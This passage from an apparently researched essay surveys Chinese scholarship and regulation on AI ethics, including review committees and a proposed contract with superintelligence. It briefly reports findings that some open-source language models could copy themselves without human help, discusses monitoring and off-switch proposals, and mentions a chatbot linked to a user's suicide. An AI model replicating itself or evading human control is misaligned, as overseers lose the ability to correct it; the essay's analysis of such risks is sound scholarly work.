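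Luo and Li's own practical proposals assign every duty to people or institutions. They say designers should predict a system's moral effects, involve the people affected and use value-sensitive design. Users should stay critical and report problems, and governments should set legal boundaries and require audits. At what they call the technical level, systems should be transparent, controllable and robust, which engineers have to ensure. The argument supports spreading responsibility more widely among humans, and starting earlier, but gives no reason to assign any of it to the machine.

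This matters when someone has to pay compensation. If a court held the hiring software one-fifth responsible for a rejected applicant's loss, either the applicant would go without a fifth of the compensation or the company would pay it anyway. Luo and Li's best reply is that harm can arise from many small contributions, none of them blameworthy alone, so no single person is guilty. That is a real problem, but the law can make a company pay for a defective product without proof that any employee was at fault and without treating the product as a subject.

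Liu Haitao and Miao Yan (2026), in *论人机混合认知系统中人工智能的认知地位*, make a similar distinction in the theory of knowledge. They accept that AI can be a working part of a person's thinking, as a notebook can, but argue that it has this status only because people hand tasks over to it, and that it gains no independent authority by this. Neither author has a known link to the Society.

### AI as a product of labour

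Marxists have a more direct reason to reject the quasi-subject. In June 2026, *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a magazine from the publisher of the Party's theoretical journal, carried a set of essays on AI titled *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*. One contributor, Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, calls AI objectified labour, meaning human work and knowledge in material form. Yang describes it as a new instrument of production that predicts patterns without consciousness, value judgements or moral responsibility, and wants to dispel the "myth" that it resembles a subject. Neither Yang nor Wang Xiaowei, another contributor, has a known link to the Society.

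AI's origin in human labour does not prove that it can never be a subject, because a thing's origin does not establish what it can do. The claim that AI lacks consciousness and judgement needs separate evidence. Yang Jianlei also writes that machines have developed from passive tools into "actively cooperating agents", which seems similar to Luo and Li's second stage. This description is compatible with the claim that AI can never be a subject only if an agent can perceive, plan and act while remaining an instrument for someone else's purposes.

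Luo and Li answer the view that AI is simply a tool well by pointing out that carmakers use the word "tool" to protect themselves. A company can give a driver-assistance system a name like Autopilot, which encourages drivers to relax, and then insist after a crash that the driver should have been watching. Treating AI as only a tool directs attention to the person using it and obscures the company's influence on that person.

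Wang Xiaowei's essay contains the best Marxist response. Marx called machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand", but he didn't see them as neutral aids to efficiency, because they reorganise work and social relations, and under capitalism their owners can use them to dominate workers. Wang concludes that the people who produce with technology, and society as a whole, should control it. A Marxist can therefore accept everything Luo and Li say about influence and still ask who owns the system and profits from it. For the hiring software, the answer is the employer and the supplier, whom an applicant would want to hold responsible. The question is less useful when a public body or a volunteer project causes harm without seeking profit.

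*Paradigm Change and Countermeasures of Knowledge Production and Communication in Generative AI* (Zheng Quan, 2024), published in the Society's journal, takes a position between these two. Zheng lists the Society and CAST's service centre for scientific societies as affiliations. Zheng thinks generative AI challenges theories of knowledge that recognise only human subjects, but that it is limited in intention, autonomy and moral judgement. Zheng calls for a clearer division of roles and responsibilities between people and AI.

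### Thinking and deciding with AI

Cheng Sumei, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, is deputy director of the Society's committee on the philosophy of physics. In an October 2025 talk at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu, Cheng argued that generative AI has produced a "human-machine hybrid cognitive subject", according to *Professor Cheng Sumei Addresses the 15th "Humanities × Technology" Thinkers' Forum* (2025), a report by the host institute, AI-HSS. Cheng placed it fifth in a series of changes in human thought, after language, writing, printing and the internet.

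Cheng listed ten challenges, including weaker expert authority, a shift in the power to decide what counts as knowledge, and a widening gap in intelligence. Another is that agreement among algorithms may become a new test of truth. If three chatbots have learned from much the same text, their agreement is little better evidence than a single answer, but a user may take it for independent confirmation.

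Cheng's account does not make the machine a moral subject, because a hybrid subject consists of a person and a machine together. But it creates a problem for Luo and Li, who rely on users to stay critical. Suppose a doctor accepts an AI diagnosis that no colleague can check. The doctor still signs the report, but without some of the knowledge that would make it fair to blame them for an error. At the Society's 2020 conference, Chen Antian asked who is responsible when AI assists a diagnosis, and that question becomes harder to answer as the assistance improves.

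Wang Guoyu, a philosopher at Fudan University and a member of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, addressed the same forum that December but has no known office in the Society. The talk's title, "Possible Paths for Moral Enhancement of AI", is misleading in English, because the talk was about how technology might improve human morality. AI-HSS's *Professor Wang Guoyu Addresses the 22nd "Humanities × Technology" Thinkers' Forum* (2025) describes three paths the talk covered. Gene editing or nanomedicine might alter people's moral dispositions, but could infringe their free will. Virtual reality might let someone experience another person's situation, but it carries a risk of mind control, and the lesson may not last once the headset is off. AI might help people make moral decisions.

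Wang Guoyu distinguished three ways in which AI could take part in a moral decision, such as a nurse's decision whether to report a colleague's mistake. As a substitute, AI makes the decision. As an adviser, it sets out the considerations and may recommend one course. As a Socratic partner, it only asks questions, such as whether the nurse would want a colleague to stay silent if the patient were a relative. Wang insists that humans must keep the final decision, which is hard to reconcile with substitution unless someone seriously reviews the result. Socratic dialogue leaves the nurse most clearly responsible, although clever questions can also steer people.

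Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has no known link to the Society, is more interested in the machine's own morality. In an interview with the People's Daily (人民日报, 2026), Zeng said that a superintelligence might become self-aware, and that it would be safer if it developed its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism than if people only instilled rules in it. Such a machine would be a much better candidate for moral agency than any of Luo and Li's examples. Zeng would rather slow development than rush ahead without a sound basis for safety.

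### Contracts with superintelligence

In July 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University proposed in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* that humans and artificial superintelligence (ASI) live under a revisable contract. Yang Qingfeng, who led the work, has no known office in the Society. One of the expert advisers, Yan Hongxiu, is a vice-president of the separate Shanghai society for dialectics of nature.

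The group calls the risk from ASI "existential", mainly meaning a change in how people exist, not only possible extinction. Yang and colleagues follow the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk in picturing people as living inside shared "spheres", from the intimate bubble of a couple to a whole nation. They argue that AI creates new spheres and changes the people inside them. Their main case is Jonathan Gavalas, an American who became attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google.

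The case shows why a relationship with a machine can be dangerous. It cannot show that ASI brings a wholly new kind of risk, because Gemini was not superintelligent. Yang and colleagues also overstate the problem when they say that nobody can measure such risks or reduce them by technical means. Researchers can test how often a chatbot encourages a distressed user to withdraw from family, and developers can change a model that does so.

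The proposed contract works through constant monitoring. When a system meets a situation that its ethical rules do not cover, it should stop and pass the matter to a standing committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's ruling then becomes a new rule in the system. To detect such situations, the software adds up a "friction" score:

*friction = (current loss 1 − reference loss 1) + … + (current loss n − reference loss n)*

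Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the next word or part of a word, so a lower probability means a higher loss. The score therefore rises when the current model predicts a text worse than an ideal reference model does. Sample code in the Chinese edition sets the limit at 0.5. With natural logarithms, the system would stop once the reference model gave the whole text about 1.65 times the probability that the current model did. If each word added 0.01, any text would cross the limit at the fifty-first word.

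A more serious problem is that surprise is not the same as moral conflict. A harmless recipe in a rare dialect could trigger the alarm, while a familiar insult might pass because it is common in both models' training data. Yang and colleagues also do not explain how to obtain the ideal reference model.

Once the alarm sounds, the system uses a four-valued logic, which allows a statement to be true, false, both or neither. In ordinary logic, a contradiction lets you prove anything. Marking the contradictory statement as "both" prevents this. In the group's example, a robot must break down a door to rescue someone but must not damage property. It marks the conflict, suspends action and reports to the committee. The person behind the door may not be able to wait for the committee to meet, and the proposal gives neither a deadline nor a default action.

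The committee would also need many members. If a service handled a billion requests a day and referred one in a million, it would send a thousand cases daily. Somebody would have to appoint the members, pay them and give them legal power over companies in several countries. The companies would have to let the system monitor users' conversations continuously. Yang and colleagues allow six months for preparation, a year for pilots and then eighteen months for global expansion. They want the system to catch over 90% of moral conflicts. The pilots would also track whether the system calls for human intervention within reasonable bounds, but the plan gives no figure for those bounds.

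Yang and colleagues propose an "Ethicist AI" to supervise the contract. It would map moral opinion to see where people agree, look for stable compromises where they don't, and test the contract against extreme scenarios. If it found a flaw, it would convene everyone concerned to renegotiate. The mapping could be useful because it would show real divisions, such as the one over abortion, without averaging them away. The compromises are much less clear. In one example, a medical AI is set to rescue the young first and a religious AI to treat all lives as equal, and the compromise puts the young first in 80% of cases and the old in 20%. Yang and colleagues call this a possible Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone, but such a state may be unfair. They also do not say how much each side would gain or lose from each outcome, so readers cannot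 check the figure.

It is also unclear who would be in charge. Yang and colleagues say that AI is not a legal or ethical subject and that humans keep the final decision. But when the parties vote on revising the contract, an ASI's vote counts as much as that of a person who refuses all technological enhancement. They reason that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a stronger ASI would have no reason to obey. But an ASI that can ignore the result has no reason to obey it under equal votes either. Software can also copy itself, so the parties would first have to agree whether a thousand copies of an ASI have one vote or a thousand.

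## From scholarship to ethics rules and a new national society

Since 2023, China has required some organisations that develop AI to put their projects before an ethics committee. These committees are much more modest than the standing committee in the Fudan group's contract. They sit inside universities and companies, and they review projects rather than users' conversations. The rules share several ideas with the philosophers' work, including responsible innovation, but it is much harder to find evidence that the Society or its officers influenced them.

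### The rules from 2021 to 2026

A national committee on AI governance issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (新一代人工智能伦理规范) on 25 September 2021 to add detail to the official principles of 2019. The norms contain six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Users may refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time or stop a system. The norms give humans final responsibility, which rules out sharing it with a machine. Developers should strengthen ethics review of their data and algorithms, but the norms contain no procedure for this and no penalties.

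In March 2022, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, which cover all of science and technology and call for a national ethics society. The later review rules cite the *Opinions* as a basis.

Ten bodies issued general rules on ethics review in September 2023, and the official notice lists CAST among them. Article 4 requires an organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up a review committee if its research involves an ethically sensitive area. Other organisations may set one up if they need it.

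Rules specific to AI came next, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft in August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists eleven issuing bodies for the draft, again including CAST. The final measures are dated 20 March 2026, and the ministry announced them on 3 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that day that ten departments had issued them. It is unconfirmed whether CAST was one of the ten.

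### Who needs a committee, and what it checks

The draft required only organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up a committee, so a company could have avoided this by saying it had no suitable staff. The final measures drop this phrase and refer to the 2023 rule. Geopolitechs's *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an unofficial translation, concludes that every university, research institution and company developing AI must now have a committee. This overstates the requirement, because the 2023 rule makes a committee compulsory only for sensitive research. An organisation without a capable committee must send any project that needs review to an outside "service centre".

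A committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members, drawn from these different fields, must attend a full review meeting. The developer submits a plan, a risk assessment and a written promise to follow the rules. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It examines six matters, which for the hiring software would lead to questions like these:

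- **Human well-being:** does the ranking do enough good to justify its risks?
- **Fairness:** did the developers choose the training data sensibly, and what have they done to prevent discrimination?
- **Control and reliability:** can the software cope with unusual applications, and can recruiters overrule it?
- **Transparency:** have the developers disclosed how the ranking works and where it may go wrong?
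- **Traceability:** do the logs hold enough information to reconstruct a decision, and are the staff qualified?
- **Privacy:** how do the developers protect applicants' data?

The final text adds privacy to the draft's five headings and moves human well-being from last to first. It also weakens the review, because the draft required applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse as well as those of intended use, while the final text mentions only the expected applications. Chen and colleagues' example of thieves exploiting image recognition is a case of misuse, so a developer could now leave it out of a submission, although a committee could still ask about it.

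After approving a project, the committee should normally review it again at least every twelve months, and it can suspend or stop the work if the risks change. This is close to Chen and colleagues' proposal for ethical judgement at every stage, but the measures leave out the negotiation they proposed with the people affected. The measures encourage public participation only in an article on ethics education, and they do not require anyone to ask job applicants what they think of the hiring software.

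Some projects also need a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint. 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, lists three kinds:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

The hiring software would probably not need the second review, since a lost job opportunity is not a safety or health risk in the ordinary sense. Developers of generative AI, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media can also skip the second review if a regulator already checks ethics when it registers or approves their systems. Outside experts might therefore never review a chatbot with millions of users.

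It is too early to judge how well the system works. The ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in provinces and cities with national zones for AI innovation. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as reasons for the programme.

### How philosophers could influence the rules

CAST is the most obvious channel for advice, because it helped to issue the 2023 rules and can assign tasks to its member societies. But the best-documented case of advice through CAST involves Fudan University. CAST and Fudan opened the CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future in November 2022, and the institute later co-published the proposal for a contract with superintelligence. The institute says that a policy journal printed its advice on AI ethics and on regulating large language models, and that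 the Ministry of Science and Technology "formally accepted" its guidelines for AI in medicine. Acceptance could mean only that the ministry received work it had commissioned. The institute does not attribute any article in the national rules to its advice, but no comparable advice from the Society is known.

A seat on a government committee would give a philosopher more direct access. The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee has a sub-committee on AI, chaired in 2024 by Gao Wen, a computer scientist with no known link to the Society. According to the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2024), Gao thought the practical course was to build an off-switch into AI, as carmakers fit brakes before a car goes on the road.

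Wang Guoyu, who sits on the national committee, is the closest link to the Society. Wang directs the Fudan institute and, according to its *Dean* page, chairs the Shanghai Society for Dialectics of Nature, which is separate from the national Society. Even if an officer of the national Society sat on the committee, that would not show what the officer proposed or whether the other members agreed. The 2021 norms do not show this either, because they name the committee that issued them but not the people who wrote them.

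Training may matter more in the long run. Every AI ethics committee now needs someone who knows ethics, and the measures support scientific societies that offer education and training. Fudan is again ahead, having admitted three cohorts to a master's degree in applied ethics, and Wang Guoyu chairs the national steering committee for such degrees. The institute also helped to develop Mirror (一鉴), an AI agent that assists ethics reviewers, and tested it at the university and its Zhongshan Hospital. The institute reports that ethics experts praised Mirror but gives no error rate, which a committee would need before relying on the tool. In 2024 the Society's journal published a study of ethics courses at seventeen universities, but the Society has no known programme for training reviewers.

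Two of that study's three authors, Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao of Tsinghua University, also wrote about governance. In *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点* (2024), they recommended value-sensitive design, more flexible regulation and review committees that balance scientists with scholars from the humanities. The 2026 measures require such a mix, but medical ethics committees had mixed disciplines long before, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. "Responsible innovation", an aim of both the 2023 rules and the 2026 measures, is also weak evidence, because officials could have taken it directly from the foreign writers whom Chen and colleagues followed.

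The final measures also allow scientific societies to write detailed rules and guidelines on AI ethics review for their own fields. The Society's committee on the philosophy of engineering could, for instance, explain how reviewers should judge a system whose effects depend on how people use it. No such guideline from the Society is known.

### A separate society for ethics

Under the 2022 Opinions, an ethics society was meant to complete the network of social organisations involved in ethics governance and to give governance stronger academic support. In *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026), the news agency Xinhua reported that Chinese scholars had done a great deal of work on bioethics, AI, engineering and research conduct. Existing groups were not enough, it explained, because the problems crossed these fields and the scholars needed to cooperate more. The subject had also become urgent after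 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.

The Society's own ethics committee could not easily have filled the gap because it is only a branch of a society for philosophers. A separate society can recruit doctors, engineers and lawyers on equal terms and deal directly with CAST. This is a likely reason for the decision, but neither Xinhua nor the sentence it quotes from the Opinions compares the two arrangements.

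Preparing the new society took more than four years. A Fudan University conference page (复旦大学, 2024) lists it, still "in preparation", as a sponsor of a meeting on 22 and 23 November 2024, alongside the Chinese Ethics Society and the national societies for psychology and chemistry. This was probably the national forum that Wang Shuo said had eleven host societies. If so, the page leaves out some of the hosts, and it is unconfirmed whether the Society for Dialectics of Nature was one of them.

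The next forum, on 21 and 22 November 2025, was about AI. The preparatory society hosted it, and the CAST–Fudan institute, Fudan's School of Philosophy and a CAST research academy organised it. More than 400 people attended, nearly 300 of them graduate students, according to *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* (CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, 2025). Wang Jinzhan, a member of CAST's leadership, asked for the society to be set up more quickly.

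Several of the talks bear on ethics review. Yang Min of Fudan reported that 11 of 32 open-source language models could copy themselves without human help, and called for governance across disciplines. Wang Shuqin of Capital Normal University warned that shared interests could corrupt reviewers. This is a real danger when a company's own staff review its products. The 2026 measures require an organisation to protect its committee's independence, but let it choose how. Wang Shuqin proposed cultivating fairness in reviewers, which would help most where they can also refuse a project without risking their jobs.

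Zheng Qinghua of Tongji University argued that alignment must be mutual, with AI learning from human feedback while people adapt to working with AI. That adaptation would worry Sun and Wang Jue, who fear that people will take on their machines' values. At the end of the forum, Wang Jinlin of Fudan proposed measuring the social and economic value AI produces per unit of energy, according to the CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future's *Closing Ceremony of the Third China Science and Technology Ethics Forum* (2025). Wang Jinlin wanted energy use to be part of ethical governance. The 2026 measures list sustainable development among what a committee considers, but do not mention energy. None of these four speakers has a known link to the Society.

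The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics held its founding meeting at Fudan on 27 November 2026, followed by its first annual conference. CAST and the Ministry of Civil Affairs approved the society, according to CAST's registration notice of the same day. CAST supervises the society and Fudan houses its secretariat. The society's first president is Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Mei promised work on standards, professional advice and training, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

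There is no record of the Society for Dialectics of Nature taking part. CAST's notice and the press reports do not mention it, and none of the people they name is known to hold office in it. They do not list all the council members or guests, so Society officers may have attended or joined. The only known connection is through Wang Guoyu, whose institute organised the 2025 forum.

### The AI researchers' own committee

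AI researchers had begun organising their own ethics work several years earlier. In 2018 Chen Xiaoping, the roboticist behind Jiajia, took on the task of setting up an ethics committee in the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Chen has no known link to the Society for Dialectics of Nature. Xinhua's *China hosts conference to promote AI ethical standards* (2019) describes Chen's plan for rules at three levels. The top level is a lasting mission for AI, which Chen thought should be both to do as much good as possible and to restrain harmful uses. The second level is ethical rules, and the third is compulsory codes, such as technical norms and product standards.

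For hiring software, the mission might be to help people find suitable work, and a rule might forbid unfair discrimination. A product standard would then have to specify which differences between men and women a developer must test for, and how large a difference is acceptable. Engineers can design the test, and philosophers can ask whether it actually measures fairness.

The AI association's ethics committee is part of a technical society, and the Society's is part of a philosophical one. The new society is an independent body that tries to bring both groups together. All three can study problems and draft guidelines, but under the 2026 measures none can approve or stop a company's project unless the authorities base a service centre within it.

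### Two criticisms of the field

Wang Shuo's paper on the field's uncertain identity appeared in February 2026, shortly before the final measures. Wang complains that scholars use "science and technology ethics" for honesty in research, for the harms of particular technologies, and for the whole order of a society that technology has changed, so two papers on the subject can have almost nothing in common. Wang proposes that the field ask how "we" can live "together" in a technological age, with machines and nature counted among "us", but this is so broad that it makes the field's boundary harder to see. Wang's more useful suggestion is to keep narrower terms such as research integrity and professional ethics distinct, and to stop using the broad term as a "basket" for everything.

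Wang also finds that the field's status as a discipline is unsettled. Official policy usually treats it as a branch of applied ethics, while some scholars want it to be an independent discipline. Wang thinks it no longer fits within applied ethics because, for example, ethical theories that judge actions by their results are hard to apply when nobody can predict the results. But Wang also opposes making it an independent discipline. Chinese scholars tried to do that for science and technology studies around the turn of the century and failed, partly because they could not secure resources or a clear place in academic assessment. Wang would rather keep an open field that many disciplines share.

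Mei Hong wants the new society to connect researchers from different disciplines, much as Wang recommends. But its charter also commits it to developing science and technology ethics as a discipline, according to the newspaper China Science Daily (*中国科技伦理学会成立 梅宏院士担任首任理事长*, 2026).

Wang's third complaint is that the research is of little use to people who govern technology. Wang notes that institutions around the world published more than 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and recommendations between 2016 and 2022, and that practical results were slow. This is poor evidence about Chinese philosophers in particular, but Wang's example of the gene-edited babies is better. Officials and experts condemned He Jiankui, while an analysis of social media found that some people cared more about China getting ahead than about international ethics. Scholars who studied only the arguments would have missed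 this. But surveys and social media analysis cannot show whether those people were right, so regulators would still need the philosophical work that Wang finds too dominant.

Li Lun of Hunan Normal University, who has no known link to the Society, made much of the same complaint in *中国科技伦理研究范式回归的契机*, a report on a 2005 conference. Li Lun wrote that scientists often dismissed work on the ethics of technology as irrelevant, while philosophers found it shallow, and hoped that bringing the two groups together would help. One speaker, Li Bocong, wanted engineers to consider ethics and the people affected when making decisions. Li Bocong later became a vice-chair of the Society's committee on the philosophy of engineering. Since Wang was still making much of this complaint two decades later, the new society will probably need to do more than hold conferences.

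Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a related criticism at the new society's first annual conference. Jiang has no known link to the Society for Dialectics of Nature. Jiang said there is plenty of consensus on ethics but too little action, because ethical principles lack specific standards for measuring conduct. *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026), in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that Jiang wants markets, social groups and citizens to share the work of governance, while the government controls the most serious matters.

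The 2026 measures only partly address Jiang's concern. They turn broad principles into questions that a committee must consider, but the questions use words like "reasonable", "effective" and "sufficient" without defining thresholds, so two committees could examine the same hiring software and reach opposite decisions while both following the rules.

Jiang may also overestimate the consensus. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 men who apply for a job are qualified, and 240 of the 1,000 women. The software shortlists 200 of the qualified men and 120 of the qualified women, and nobody else. Qualified men and women have the same one-in-two chance, so the software passes a test of equal treatment for equally qualified people. But women's overall shortlisting rate is too low for the four-fifths rule. People who all support "fairness" may disagree about which test should count, especially if they also doubt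 the employer's idea of a qualified applicant. Mei Hong's society has promised to help write standards, and its members will have to settle such disagreements before they can set a numerical threshold in a standard.
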